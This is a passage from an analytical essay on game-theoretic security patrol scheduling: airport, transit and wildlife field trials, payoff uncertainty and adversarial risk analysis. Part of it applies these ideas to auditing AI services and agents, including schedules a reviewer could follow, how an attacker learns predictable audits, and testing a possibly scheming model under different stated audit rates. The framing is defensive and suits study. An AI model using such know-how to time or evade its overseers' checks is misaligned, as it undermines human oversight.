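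Arrest records are weak evidence of ARMOR's effect. Checkpoints at the airport found 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full calendar year. But a larger budget had also paid for more checkpoints, and the police had begun moving them during the day, so they would probably have found more drugs with any schedule. ARMOR's payoffs also concern terrorist attacks, which these figures don't measure.

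The Coast Guard added no resources when it adopted PROTECT, which makes its comparison more useful. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) says that patrols became less predictable and that the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in the port. The schedule directly made patrols less predictable, but the additional reports could also reflect a rise in crime or more attentive crews.

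### The transit trial

Fare evasion is common enough to allow a controlled experiment. The Los Angeles Metro had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers, and a 2007 estimate put its losses from evasion at $5.6 million. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) first had to fix patrol schedules that became useless once officers missed a train. This happened in four of five early trials, when officers stopped to write citations or help passengers.

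In simulations of one line, a 5% chance of delay at each step raised fare evasion from 11% to 74% if officers abandoned the schedule after an interruption. With the new version of TRUSTS, which planned for delays and gave officers a fresh schedule on a smartphone, evasion barely rose.

The trial took place on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Pairs of officers patrolled for up to two hours a day, following either the game's schedule or one in which every possible next step was equally likely, without being told which. They could ask for a new schedule from a different location if they thought the current one was unproductive.

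| | Game's schedule | Even random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Total patrol time | 855 minutes | 765 minutes |
| Passengers checked per half hour | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare evaders caught per half hour | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Changes officers made by choice | 0 | 8 |

Officers caught 63% more fare evaders with the game's schedule, a statistically significant difference. But they also checked 59% more passengers, so nearly all of the improvement came from sending officers to busier places, not to places where an unusually large share of riders evaded fares. A simpler schedule that favoured busy stations and trains might have done as well, and Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to test one that always used the most crowded locations. They expect such a schedule to fail once riders learn where the officers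 are.

The statistical test treats each half hour as independent, although half hours from the same day share the same officers and conditions. With only 21 days of data, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the test implies. Officers repeatedly sent to quiet stations may also have guessed which schedule they had. However, the officers' eight voluntary changes probably improved the random schedule's results, making it harder for the game-theoretic schedule to outperform it.

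The trial was too short for riders to learn the patrol pattern and respond to it. It therefore tested how well the game placed officers among riders who behaved as usual, but not whether committing to a random schedule deters fare evasion.

A separate trial of patrols against theft on the Metro lasted only two days. Officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, which An and Tambe count as a good result. The trial had no comparison schedule, so those numbers are little evidence of how well the method works.

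### Finding snares in Uganda

Rangers also have too much ground to cover. At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres. PAWS divides a park into one-kilometre squares, predicts from past patrol records where poachers will be active, and plans patrols accordingly.

The first versions of PAWS predicted poaching with a game-theoretic model of how poachers choose among targets. Perrault and colleagues, who include some of its developers, write that this was only partly successful with real data. Rangers had found snares in very few squares, and they might have missed snares in the others. Later versions therefore predicted poaching with other machine-learning methods and used the game only to plan patrols.

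Two field tests in Queen Elizabeth National Park checked the predictions:

- In the first, rangers spent a month in two areas that they seldom patrolled but that the model considered likely to attract poachers. They found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91% of past months.
- The second lasted eight months and covered 27 areas, some with a high predicted risk and some with a low one. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas.

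The second test is much stronger because it compares areas over the same period and accounts for the distance walked. Finding snares is also useful in itself, since a removed snare can no longer kill an animal. But both tests concern the prediction of poaching, and neither compares patrols planned with the game against patrols sent to the areas with the highest predicted risk, so the game's own contribution is unknown.

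### Why deterrence is hard to measure

An attack deterred by a patrol leaves no record, so measuring deterrence directly would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without the patrol. Pita and colleagues identify three further obstacles: agencies keep their data secret, it may be unethical to remove protection for an experiment, and conditions such as the economy or the number of travellers keep changing.

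Because attacks are rare, even a long period without one is weak evidence that a security scheduler works. If an airport can expect one attack every 20 years without a scheduler, and the scheduler halves that rate, the chance of ten years without an attack rises only from 61% to 78%.

Arrests are more frequent but hard to interpret, because deterrence reduces them and better detection increases them. If 1,000 drivers a year carry illegal guns and checkpoints catch 3% of them, the police make 30 arrests. If better checkpoints deter half of those drivers and catch 6% of the rest, the police still make 30 arrests, although 470 guns get through instead of 970.

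A study that alternated between old and new schedules would be informative only if each schedule lasted long enough for attackers to notice. Jain and colleagues estimate that this would take six months to a year, during which everything else relevant to security would have to stay the same, and they decided against it. Deterring an attack in one place can lead to an attack somewhere else. Taylor and colleagues count that as a success for the airport, because ARMOR was meant to protect the airport, but a national government might see it differently.

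### The savings claim and later use

These schedulers are said to have saved the US government more than $100 million. The most likely basis for this claim is benefit-cost studies by CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that the Department of Homeland Security funded. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022) summarise the results in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*. The median estimates of net benefit were $529.8 million for IRIS, $35.5 million for PROTECT and $29.0 million for ARMOR. The estimates for PROTECT and ARMOR add up to only $64.5 million, so any total above $100 million depends on IRIS.

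These are modelled net benefits, not reductions in agency budgets. The studies treat ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving and PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), which covers airport patrols and air marshals, reports large uncertainties about how much risk the projects removed. It assumes rational decisions in order to value relative gains in security without an estimate of the absolute level. For instance, if a schedule lets ten marshals do the work of twelve, an analyst could value it at the pay of two marshals without knowing whether marshals stop any hijackings.

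The estimates are not fully independent either, because CREATE also funded research on ARMOR. CREATE's analysts found that benefits exceeded costs in all 25 projects they selected, so it's hard to know how they would have rated a failure. I take the figures as evidence that the software was cheap compared with the operations it scheduled. ARMOR cost about $1.1 million and IRIS about $1.8 million, so even a small improvement in a national air marshal programme could pay for both.

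Continued use is another kind of evidence. Perrault and colleagues reported in 2020 that the airport police had used ARMOR for ten years, that IRIS was still in use, and that PAWS was being added to SMART, patrol software adopted by more than 800 protected areas. This doesn't show which schedulers are running in 2026, but even ten years of use is unusual. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, cite a finding that 72% of AI projects for social impact never get past research and development.

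### How much comes from randomising

The old checkpoint schedule at Los Angeles airport was predictable, and any random schedule would have fixed that. Giving valuable targets more protection can improve a schedule further. Solving the game also accounts for how an attacker would respond to that protection.

The earlier example of one reviewer and two AI services shows how the benefit can divide. The table assumes that an attacker can wait for a gap in a predictable rotation. "In proportion to value" means that the reviewer spends two thirds of her time on the first service, where the company loses 8 from an unguarded attack, and one third on the second, where it loses 4.

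| Reviewer's schedule | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Predictable rotation | 8 |
| Random, equal time | 4 |
| Random, in proportion to value | 2.67 |
| Solution of the game | 2.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from randomising at all, and most of the rest comes from simple weighting, but solving the game can contribute a larger share. In the earlier example of one air marshal and four flights, the attacker's expected payoff is 3 if the marshal picks flights evenly at random, 2.4 if she picks them in proportion to value, and 1.85 if she follows the game's solution. Moving from proportional weighting to the game's solution therefore provides almost half of the total improvement over an even random schedule.

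None of the field tests separates these effects. The transit trial compared the game's schedule with a uniformly random one, and ARMOR replaced a nearly fixed schedule. An organisation without reliable payoff estimates could start with a weighted random schedule and use it as a baseline for judging whether the full game is worth the effort.

### Lessons for AI oversight

The transit trial's lesson applies to any team with a limited number of reviewers. If a security incident takes a reviewer away from her planned audits, the company needs a way to draw a new schedule from that point. Otherwise she may resume with whatever audits are most convenient, which an attacker could learn to predict.

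AI companies can measure results more easily than airports can. Taylor and colleagues contrast physical security with fraud detection, where attacks are frequent, investigators can often establish afterwards which cases were fraudulent, and a company can try several detection methods on the same data. Much misuse of AI services resembles fraud in these respects. A company could apply two audit schedules to the same logged conversations and count how many known violations each selects, without leaving any customer unprotected. It could also plant violations of its own without endangering anyone, whereas a mock attack on an airport can endanger the people who carry it out.

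Such a test should report both the number of violations found and the share of audited conversations that contain them. Otherwise, a schedule could look better merely because it audits more conversations, just as the game's schedule in Los Angeles checked more passengers.

Replaying old logs can't measure deterrence, because the users in them have already acted. To measure it, a company would have to apply different audit rates to separate groups of accounts for long enough that users noticed. With AI agents, it could run the same model on the same task under different stated audit rates, whereas police can't rerun a smuggler's decision under different patrol rates. The result would be informative only if the model behaved in deployment as it did in the test.

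The field record is less useful for rare and severe events, such as the theft of a company's most capable model. Like airport attacks, these events are infrequent and secret, and the airport studies never measured how much ARMOR reduced the risk of an attack. An AI company's targets can also change faster than an airport's. The company can add a service in a week, which creates a new set of payoffs to estimate, while An and Tambe note that an airport's layout may change once in two or three years.

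## The objection to common knowledge of payoffs

The experts who supplied ARMOR's payoffs had to estimate what a terrorist would gain from each road into the airport, because they could not get this information from terrorists. Critics see such guesses as a weakness of game theory in general. A strategy that is best for one set of payoffs may not be best if the real payoffs differ, and the other side often has good reason to hide its payoffs.

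### What the critics say

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists eight criticisms of classical game theory. One is that the theory generally assumes all players hold the same beliefs about each other and know that they do. In an auction with three bidders, two of them may well disagree about what the item is worth to the third, and both will keep their estimates private. Another is that attackers conceal their preferences. Analysts often use a single guess for these preferences, although the solution can be sensitive to it. The list also includes opponents who reason less perfectly than the theory assumes, games with several equilibria, and games that are too hard to solve. Banks and colleagues concede that none of these criticisms is decisive.

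They also promote an alternative, adversarial risk analysis, which advises one player based on that player's beliefs about the other. But economists who rely on game theory make a similar complaint. Robert Wilson wrote in 1987 that game theory is good at analysing trading rules that everyone really knows, but deficient when it treats other things as common knowledge, such as one player's estimate of another's preferences. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote, in a passage that Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013) quote at the start of *Robust Virtual Implementation*. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine, and work such as *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) still responds to it. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) make the same criticism of mechanism design, the study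 of how to choose rules so that self-interested players produce a wanted result.

Assuming that a regulator knows too much can make a rule look far better than it is. Suppose careless developers think that 70% of their rivals are careless, while careful developers think 40% are. A regulator who knew this could pay a developer for an accurate forecast about its rivals and learn from the answer whether the developer was careless, but no real regulator knows which beliefs go with which kind of developer. Artemov and colleagues point out that a well-known result from 1988 works in this way. A planner who knows which beliefs go with which preferences can infer the preferences and take all the players' gains.

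### Four separate assumptions

The objection covers four assumptions, and a model can make one without the others. In the example of one reviewer and two AI services, they would be:

- *Known payoffs.* The company knows that the first service is worth 8 to the attacker if it is unguarded.
- *Shared beliefs about types.* If the company is unsure what kind of attacker it faces, the two sides agree on the probability of each kind and know that they agree.
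- *Known reasoning.* The company knows that the attacker compares his expected payoffs and picks the highest. He might instead choose by habit or at random.
- *Known actions.* The attacker can only attack one of the two services.

A mistake about the available actions can make the rest of the analysis irrelevant. With 60% coverage of the first service, the attacker expects a payoff of 2 from attacking either service. If he could also bribe an employee, with an expected payoff of 3, he would do that instead, and the reviewer's schedule would make no difference.

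The table shows what players must know in order to work out their strategies in the main models so far.

| Model | Payoffs | Beliefs about types | Reasoning | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption game | User knows the developer's | No types in the basic version | User knows the developer will maximise its payoff | Careful or careless |
| Repeated user-developer game | Players need only see who does better | No types | Players copy success | Fixed list of strategies |
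| Confidence Game | Both know the fee and the user's effort | Both share starting probabilities for honesty and ability | Each expects equilibrium play | High or low report |
| Inspection game | Each knows the other's | No types | Each expects equilibrium play | Check or not, violate or comply |
| Security game | Defender knows the attacker's | With several types, defender needs its own probabilities | Defender knows the attacker will pick his best target | One attack on a listed target |

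Security games require less than common knowledge of payoffs. The attacker observes the coverage, so he needs to know only that and his own payoffs, not the defender's payoffs or beliefs. The more doubtful assumption is that the defender knows the attacker well, and models of attacks on machine-learning systems often have the same problem. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a model in which the attacker knows everything about the defender's predictive model, and the defender knows all of the attacker's costs and possible actions.

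### What a wrong payoff costs

Suppose the attacker actually values the first service at 9 instead of 8, while the company's losses stay the same. With 60% coverage, he expects 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 from attacking it and still expects 2 from attacking the second service. He therefore attacks the first, and the company's expected loss rises from 2.4 to 3.2.

| Attacker's true value for the first service | Loss with 60% coverage | Loss with 65% coverage | Lowest possible loss |
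|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.59 |

Only 0.1 of the 0.8 increase was unavoidable, since a company that knew the true value was 9 would still lose 2.5. The size of the error hardly matters, because the 60–40 split leaves the attacker indifferent and any underestimate of the first service makes him attack it. Even a true value of 8.1 would raise the loss to 3.2. Overestimates do much less harm. A company that moved to 65% coverage would lose slightly more if its estimate was right, but it would be protected against underestimates as long as the true value was no more than about 10.1.

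Errors about payoffs can do more harm in an audit. The auditor in the inspection game could deter every violation by committing to check 21% of cases, for a loss of 0.21 per case. The auditor estimated that an undetected violation is worth 2 to the developer, and this commitment works only if the true value is less than about 2.13. If the true value is 3, the developer violates every time. An auditor that loses 20 from each violation and gains 9 from each check that catches one would then lose 20 − 0.21 × 9 = 18.11 per case. Checking 30% of cases would have deterred the developer for a loss of 0.30 per case.

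### The assumptions in cybersecurity models

The 2024 survey by Collins and colleagues shows how common these assumptions are in a neighbouring field. Of the models in its 80 papers, 76% had only two players, usually an attacker and a defender, and 79% used a Nash equilibrium or a close variant as the solution. In all eight kinds of model that the survey identifies, a defender must know who the players are and what each can do before it can calculate its strategy. In seven, it must also know everyone's payoffs. The exception is Bayesian games, which make up 12 of the 79 models in the survey's count by type. Even these typically allow for only two possible sets of payoffs when modelling long, stealthy attacks.

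Some of the payoffs have no clear basis. In an early model of intrusion detection that Collins and colleagues reproduce, the defender loses 1 from a false alarm and 5 from a missed attack. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore attacks 20% of the time. If the defender lost 50 from a missed attack, the predicted rate would be 2%. The model provides no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth, because its payoffs have no units.

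The survey by Collins and colleagues doesn't cover how many of the models researchers have tested against real data, because nobody has settled how to measure the payoffs and other quantities. That is also a reason to expect few good tests. None of the models included a full statement of what its players had to know. The sample is also limited. It combines highly cited papers with papers from 2017 to 2022, and it covers four cybersecurity applications but no trust games.

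Some models of defences that keep changing a system's configuration take their payoffs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, in which experts rate how severe a software flaw is and how easy it is to exploit. Commercial scanners can also list attackers' possible actions if attackers use only publicly disclosed flaws. A company that runs AI services could use both methods for ordinary software flaws, but neither would show how much an attacker wants a particular model or its data.

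### Whether AI systems have payoffs

A developer's payoffs are largely money, so an analyst can estimate them from prices, costs and fines. Payoffs are harder to estimate when the player is an AI system, as in the Confidence Game or an audit of a system that might be scheming. Developers choose the training data and rewards, but the preferences that emerge from training may not match either. In the trust games of Kumar and colleagues, for instance, training two copies of Qwen on different invented articles made one far less willing to send money than the other.

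Payoffs can describe a player only if its preferences are consistent. If it prefers A to B and B to C but C to A, no set of numbers can represent those preferences. Most of the models here also require payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another. In the example above, the attacker prefers an unguarded first service to an unguarded second one whether the first is worth 8 or 9 to him, but the difference changes which service he attacks.

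Language models partly meet these conditions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports that recent studies asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes found coherent preferences that differ from model to model. Developers had not intended some of these preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines more than 1.2 million choices by five models in five deployment contexts. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across contexts, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another shifted by large factors. A stable ranking is enough for the adoption game, where the user needs to know only that the developer prefers carelessness to care, but setting a checking rate or dividing a reviewer's time also requires knowing the trade-off rates.

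Other studies found less consistency. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in specific situations, such as those involving investment risk or fairness. Even subtle changes of context could lead a model to depart from a principle it had stated. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments, such as how much a person would pay, in examples about flights, apartments and hotels. No single set of payoffs could closely reproduce the answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, not their own, but such judgments matter when an agent buys or negotiates for a user, because the agent may be acting on payoffs that the user doesn't have.

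Even coherent preferences may not affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman offered models a reward for better work, using outcomes the models had strongly preferred in choice tests. The work was no better than when the models were offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing. Other explanations are possible, since the models may already have been doing their best or may have doubted the offer. But if the result holds more widely, a penalty that a model says it dislikes may not deter it from breaking a rule.

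Models sometimes act on payoffs that a prompt assigns to them. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b nearly always chose the report that its own estimates favoured, but in the regulation game Mistral Large mostly enforced the rules even when its prompt made that a losing choice. AI systems are easier to study than terrorists, because researchers can give a model the same choice thousands of times. The evidence so far suggests that they should do this with the task and context they care about, rather than infer payoffs from a general survey of the model's preferences.

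### How far types answer the objection

Harsanyi himself called it a major deficiency that game theory dealt almost entirely with games whose rules and payoffs everyone knew. His types can represent a lot of uncertainty. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither knows its rival's costs or how much its rival knows about its own. Before play begins, two chance events determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and two more determine what each firm learns about the other. But both firms know the probability of every combination of these events.

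Banks and colleagues reply that this common prior is still unrealistic, especially in security. Small disagreements about probabilities can matter in other settings too. Suppose a user will adopt a service if she thinks there is a 50% chance that its developer is careless, but not if she thinks the chance is 60%. A careful developer pays 1 to launch the service because it believes her estimate is 50%. If her estimate is actually 60%, she declines and the developer loses that 1. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019) note in *Insider threat modeling* that methods for solving Bayesian games without a common prior exist but "have not caught on".

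Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have different preferences but have been unwilling to treat probabilities as equally personal. The usual defence is that people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so any disagreement must come from different information. But Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if players have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Developers and their critics have disagreed in public about the risks of AI for years, which is hard to reconcile with a common prior.

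A more technical defence is that a common prior restricts beliefs less than it seems to. Lipman (2003) proves in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that if the players in a finite model agree on what is possible, their beliefs about each other's beliefs can fit a common prior up to any finite level. A modeller who cares only about the first ten levels can therefore assume a common prior without distorting them.

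However, an equilibrium can depend on higher levels of knowledge about what others know. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 email game. Two players each choose a safe action or a risky one, and the risky one benefits them only if conditions are good and both choose it. Conditions are probably bad. If they are good, the first player's computer emails the second's, and the computers then take turns confirming each other's messages until one is lost.

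If the second player receives no message, he thinks conditions are probably bad, so he plays safe. If the first player gets no confirmation, she knows that either her email or his reply got lost. It is slightly more likely that her email got lost, since he could reply only if it arrived. He therefore probably received nothing and will play safe. She plays safe too, because she would lose more by taking the risk alone than she would gain by taking it together with him. The same argument then applies to a player who has received one message, then two, and so on. Both play safe even after a thousand confirmations, although taking the risk together would be an equilibrium if it were common knowledge that conditions were good.

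Real people would probably take the risk after a few confirmations. Banks and colleagues cite studies in which people rarely reasoned more than two steps ahead, except in highly structured games such as chess. The email game therefore counts against assuming perfect reasoning as well as assuming common knowledge.

Types are more useful in a security game, where the defender needs only its own probabilities. If the company thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that the attacker values the first service at 9 instead of 8, it should raise coverage from 60% to just over 62.5%. Its expected loss is then about 2.5 whichever value is correct. But the company can only assign probabilities to possibilities it has thought of. If it hasn't considered bribery, adding more types of attacker who choose between the same two services won't help.

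### Assuming a well-informed attacker

A defender can avoid guessing what an attacker knows by assuming the attacker knows the whole defence. Collins and colleagues compare Stackelberg games to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a cipher should be secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. In a security game, the coverage probabilities are public, and the reviewer's location at any moment corresponds to the key.

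Rios Insua and colleagues think the assumption of perfect knowledge is almost never realistic, except perhaps for insiders, but is still useful when the defender moves first and the attacker has time to study the system. In their test, a program recognised 99% of handwritten digits, but its accuracy fell to 62% when an attacker altered the images slightly. The attack required exact knowledge of the program's internal numbers. Anyone can get these numbers for an open-weight language model by downloading it, so the assumption is quite reasonable there.

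Assuming that the attacker sees the coverage isn't always as cautious as it sounds. In the two-service example, the company expects to lose 2.4 to an attacker who sees the coverage and 2.67 to one who doesn't, because the model assumes that the first kind breaks ties in the company's favour. The best coverage is 60% either way, so the assumption changes the expected loss but not the schedule. The assumption also covers only what the attacker knows, so the company still has to estimate his payoffs. Its loss of 3.2 came from misjudging the payoffs of an attacker who saw its coverage perfectly.

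### Players who copy or learn

The users in the evolutionary models copied whoever did better and didn't need to know anything about developers' payoffs. Economists often treat an equilibrium similarly, as a prediction of where players will settle after adjusting to results. Collins and colleagues point out that a defender in cybersecurity wants advice rather than a prediction. The defender has to calculate the equilibrium in advance, which requires knowledge that players who learn by experience don't need.

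Evolutionary models therefore answer the objection when they are used to describe a market, but much less well when they are used to give advice. A regulator who wants to know whether conditional trust will work still has to find out whether enforcement costs 0.5 or 5. The populations can also adopt only the strategies the modeller has listed. Bashir and colleagues, for example, left out developers that exploit a good record. And learning requires frequent feedback, which a company won't get from rare events such as the theft of a model.

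### Directions instead of numbers

Many modellers would say that they never meant their payoffs to be accurate. A simple model can show which behaviour the incentives favour, and some of its conclusions hold for any payoffs ranked in the same order. In the adoption game, for example, the user declines to adopt whether a careful service is worth 4 or 40 to her, because her benefit doesn't change what the developer prefers.

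This defence works well for the adoption game and for the regulator who never gains by enforcing, as long as the model includes the payoffs that matter. It is weaker for a security game, whose purpose is to produce a schedule. Errors in the payoffs do not change the general advice to randomise and to favour the targets that attackers want most, but they can change whether the schedule should protect a target 60% or 65% of the time.

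Predictions about the direction of an effect can also be wrong. The inspection game predicts that a larger penalty will leave the violation rate unchanged, whatever the exact payoffs. In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, people stole less when the penalty was higher, even though the researchers had set every payoff. Either the players didn't reason as the theory assumes or they cared about more than their points. In both cases, better estimates of the penalty or the cost of a check would not have corrected the prediction.

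## Adversarial risk analysis

A company rarely knows an attacker's payoffs or how the attacker makes decisions, but it can assign probabilities to the possibilities. In adversarial risk analysis, an analyst uses these probabilities to model the attacker's decision and estimate how likely each attack is, then recommends the defence with the highest expected payoff for the company. The method doesn't involve finding an equilibrium, so the attacker doesn't need to share or know the company's beliefs.

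The idea dates from 1982, when Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, and separately Howard Raiffa, proposed that a player should assign probabilities to an opponent's choices as it would to any other uncertain event. Harsanyi and others criticized this approach. According to Banks and colleagues, the early proposals lacked a formal method for finding the probabilities. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks supplied one in 2009, and researchers have since applied it to Somali piracy, convoy routes and railway security.

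### From beliefs to a defence

Suppose the attacker sees the defence before he acts. The defender then takes five steps:

1. It lists its possible defences *d* and the possible attacks *a*, and writes down its own expected payoff *u*(*d*, *a*) for each pair.
2. It places probability distributions over what it doesn't know about the attacker, such as how much he values each target and how likely he thinks he is to succeed.
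3. It draws one set of values from these distributions and finds the attack that would give him the highest expected payoff against *d*. It repeats this *K* times, where *K* might be 1,000.
4. It estimates the probability of each attack as the share of draws in which that attack was his best choice:

   *p*(*a* | *d*) = (number of draws in which *a* is best) / *K*.

5. After doing this for every defence, it chooses the one with the highest expected payoff,

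   *U*(*d*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *d*) *u*(*d*, *a*).

In the example of one reviewer and two AI services, let the attacker's value for the unguarded first service be *V*, which the company thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 7 and 9. The company still loses 8 if he succeeds there. When the reviewer covers the first service with probability *c*, the attacker expects *V*(1 − *c*) − 2*c* from attacking it and 5*c* − 1 from attacking the second. He therefore chooses the first service if

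*V* > (7*c* − 1)/(1 − *c*).

At *c* = 0.6 the right-hand side is 8, so he chooses the first service in about half of the draws. The company loses 3.2 on average when he does and 2.4 when he doesn't, for an expected loss of 2.8.

| Coverage of first service | Chance that he attacks it | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 86% | 3.21 |
| 60% | 50% | 2.8 |
| 61% | 31% | 2.65 |
| 62.5% | 0% | 2.5 |
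| 65% | 0% | 2.6 |

The best choice is 62.5% coverage of the first service, because that removes the attacker's reason to attack it even if he values it at 9. Any more would only weaken protection of the second service. A company that treated its best guess of that value, 8, as certain would choose 60% and expect to lose 2.4, when it should expect to lose 2.8.

The best defence doesn't always rule out the more damaging attack. If *V* could be anywhere between 4 and 12, the company should cover the first service about 65% of the time and accept a 23% chance that the attacker targets it. Deterring him at every possible value of *V* would require covering the first service 68% of the time, which would leave the second too exposed.

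Spreading *V* over a range also removes the awkward assumption that an indifferent attacker does what suits the company, because the probability of indifference is now zero.

Banks and colleagues prove that when the attacker sees the defence, this calculation gives the same answer as a Bayesian game that uses the company's distribution as the prior over the attacker's types. They present their method as a practical way to specify the types and the prior. Joshi and colleagues note that adversarial risk analysis also saves work in games where everyone moves at once. With five players, the analyst needs four distributions, one for each opponent, while a Bayesian game needs 20.

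### Attackers who don't maximise

Attackers may not choose the attack with the highest expected payoff. They may not even be able to work out which attack that is, because intruders in an unfamiliar network seldom know their chances of success. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that researchers usually overlook this when they model attackers.

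Adversarial risk analysis can assign probabilities to several ways the attacker might reason. Suppose the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the attacker maximises his payoff and a 20% chance that he picks a service at random. With 62.5% coverage, its expected loss is 2.5 against the first kind of attacker and 2.75 against the second, or 2.55 overall. This coverage remains the best choice unless the company puts the chance of a random attacker above two thirds, in which case it should always guard the first service. The company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of how rational the attacker is.

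### What the attacker thinks the defender thinks

If the attacker can't see the coverage, his choice depends on what he expects it to be. Suppose he expects an even split. He then attacks the first service, so the company should always guard it. If he foresees that, he attacks the second service, so the company should always guard the second. If he foresees that too, he attacks the first, and the company loses 8.

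Each extra step of reasoning reverses the advice and requires more guesses. To model an attacker who thinks one step ahead, the company needs one distribution for the attacker's payoffs, one for his beliefs about how attacks turn out and one for his beliefs about the company's defence. To model an attacker who thinks two steps ahead, it needs five distributions.

Banks and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information. There they use a non-informative distribution, which treats the remaining possibilities as equally likely. In the example, the company might treat every level of coverage the attacker could expect as equally likely. He attacks the first service if he expects less than 60% coverage there, so the company puts the chance of that attack at 60%. Its best response is to guard the first service all the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

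This answer ends the regress, but the result is fragile. An attacker who guesses how the company reasoned will attack the second service, and the company will lose 4. A 60–40 split would limit its expected loss to 3.2. Other estimates lead to the same problem. When the attacker can't see the coverage, the best choice under this method is always to guard the first service if the chance of an attack there is above one third, and always to guard the second if it is below. A mixed strategy is equally good only when the chance is exactly one third.

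A fixed choice may make sense for a single decision, but repeating it every week makes a company's schedule predictable. The company would do better to assume that attackers will learn the coverage, which again gives 62.5%.

Another answer is to assign probabilities to how many steps ahead the opponent thinks, since people seldom go beyond two. Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) by simulating a convoy crossing a grid of 36 road junctions. At each turn, an opponent could cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%. A simple opponent chose the junction with the highest payoff, while a more strategic one expected the convoy to avoid that junction and usually chose the second best. The convoy's commander started with no view about which kind of opponent she faced and updated her beliefs as she travelled.

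The convoy earned about 70 points without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Modeling an opponent gained nearly 5 points when there was one and lost about as much when there wasn't. In this setting, a commander should therefore model an opponent only if she thinks one is more likely than not to be present. The test favored the method because every opponent was one of the two kinds she had considered.

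### The spam-filter experiment

In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) applied the method to spam. They used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and recorded only whether each email contained each of 54 words. The standard filter was naive Bayes, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. A simulated spammer could add one word to each spam email to make it look legitimate. The spammer gained 5 if the email got through, lost 5 if the filter caught it, and lost 0.5 for adding a word.

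The new filter considers which original emails could have become the one it received. Let *x*′ be the email received and *x* a possible original. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter blocks *x*′ when

*p*(spam) Σₓ *p*(*x* → *x*′) *p*(*x* | spam) > *p*(legitimate) *p*(*x*′ | legitimate),

where *p*(*x* → *x*′) is the estimated probability that the spammer would turn *x* into *x*′.

For example, suppose an email contains "free" and "meeting". In the training data, 6 legitimate emails and 2 spam emails contain both words, so the standard filter lets it through. But another 20 spam emails contain "free" but not "meeting", and the new filter estimates that the spammer would add "meeting" to 16 of them. That makes an estimated 18 spam emails with both words against 6 legitimate ones, so the new filter blocks the email.

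The table shows average results over 100 random training-test splits of the emails. Rios Insua and colleagues report the results in the first row.

| Filter | Accuracy | Legitimate email blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19.0% |
| Standard, under attack | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial risk analysis, under attack | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

(The published tables give 68.0% for legitimate email blocked by the standard filter, but the accuracy figures are possible only with about 6.8%.)

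The new filter did better under attack than the standard one did without an attack. Naveiro and colleagues suggest that accounting for an attacker stops the filter from relying too heavily on details of its training data. They also point out that the penalty for adding a word was so small that the spammer nearly always added one. An email that looked like unaltered spam was therefore probably legitimate, which the filter could use to classify it. A real spammer would behave less predictably. The simulated spammer's payoffs also matched the averages of the distributions the filter used, so the test that produced the 91.9% favoured the filter.

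A comparison with a game-theoretic filter is more informative, because that filter was also designed to handle an attack. It used an exact figure for the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught, while the new filter used a distribution around the same figure. Naveiro and colleagues then moved the spammer's actual estimate away from that figure. When the two were close, the filters performed about equally well, though the new one did worse if its distribution was too wide. As the gap widened, the new filter's lead grew. Its accuracy stayed above 87% in every version of the test. The researchers varied only the spammer's estimate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new filter performs when its assumptions about his payoffs are wrong.

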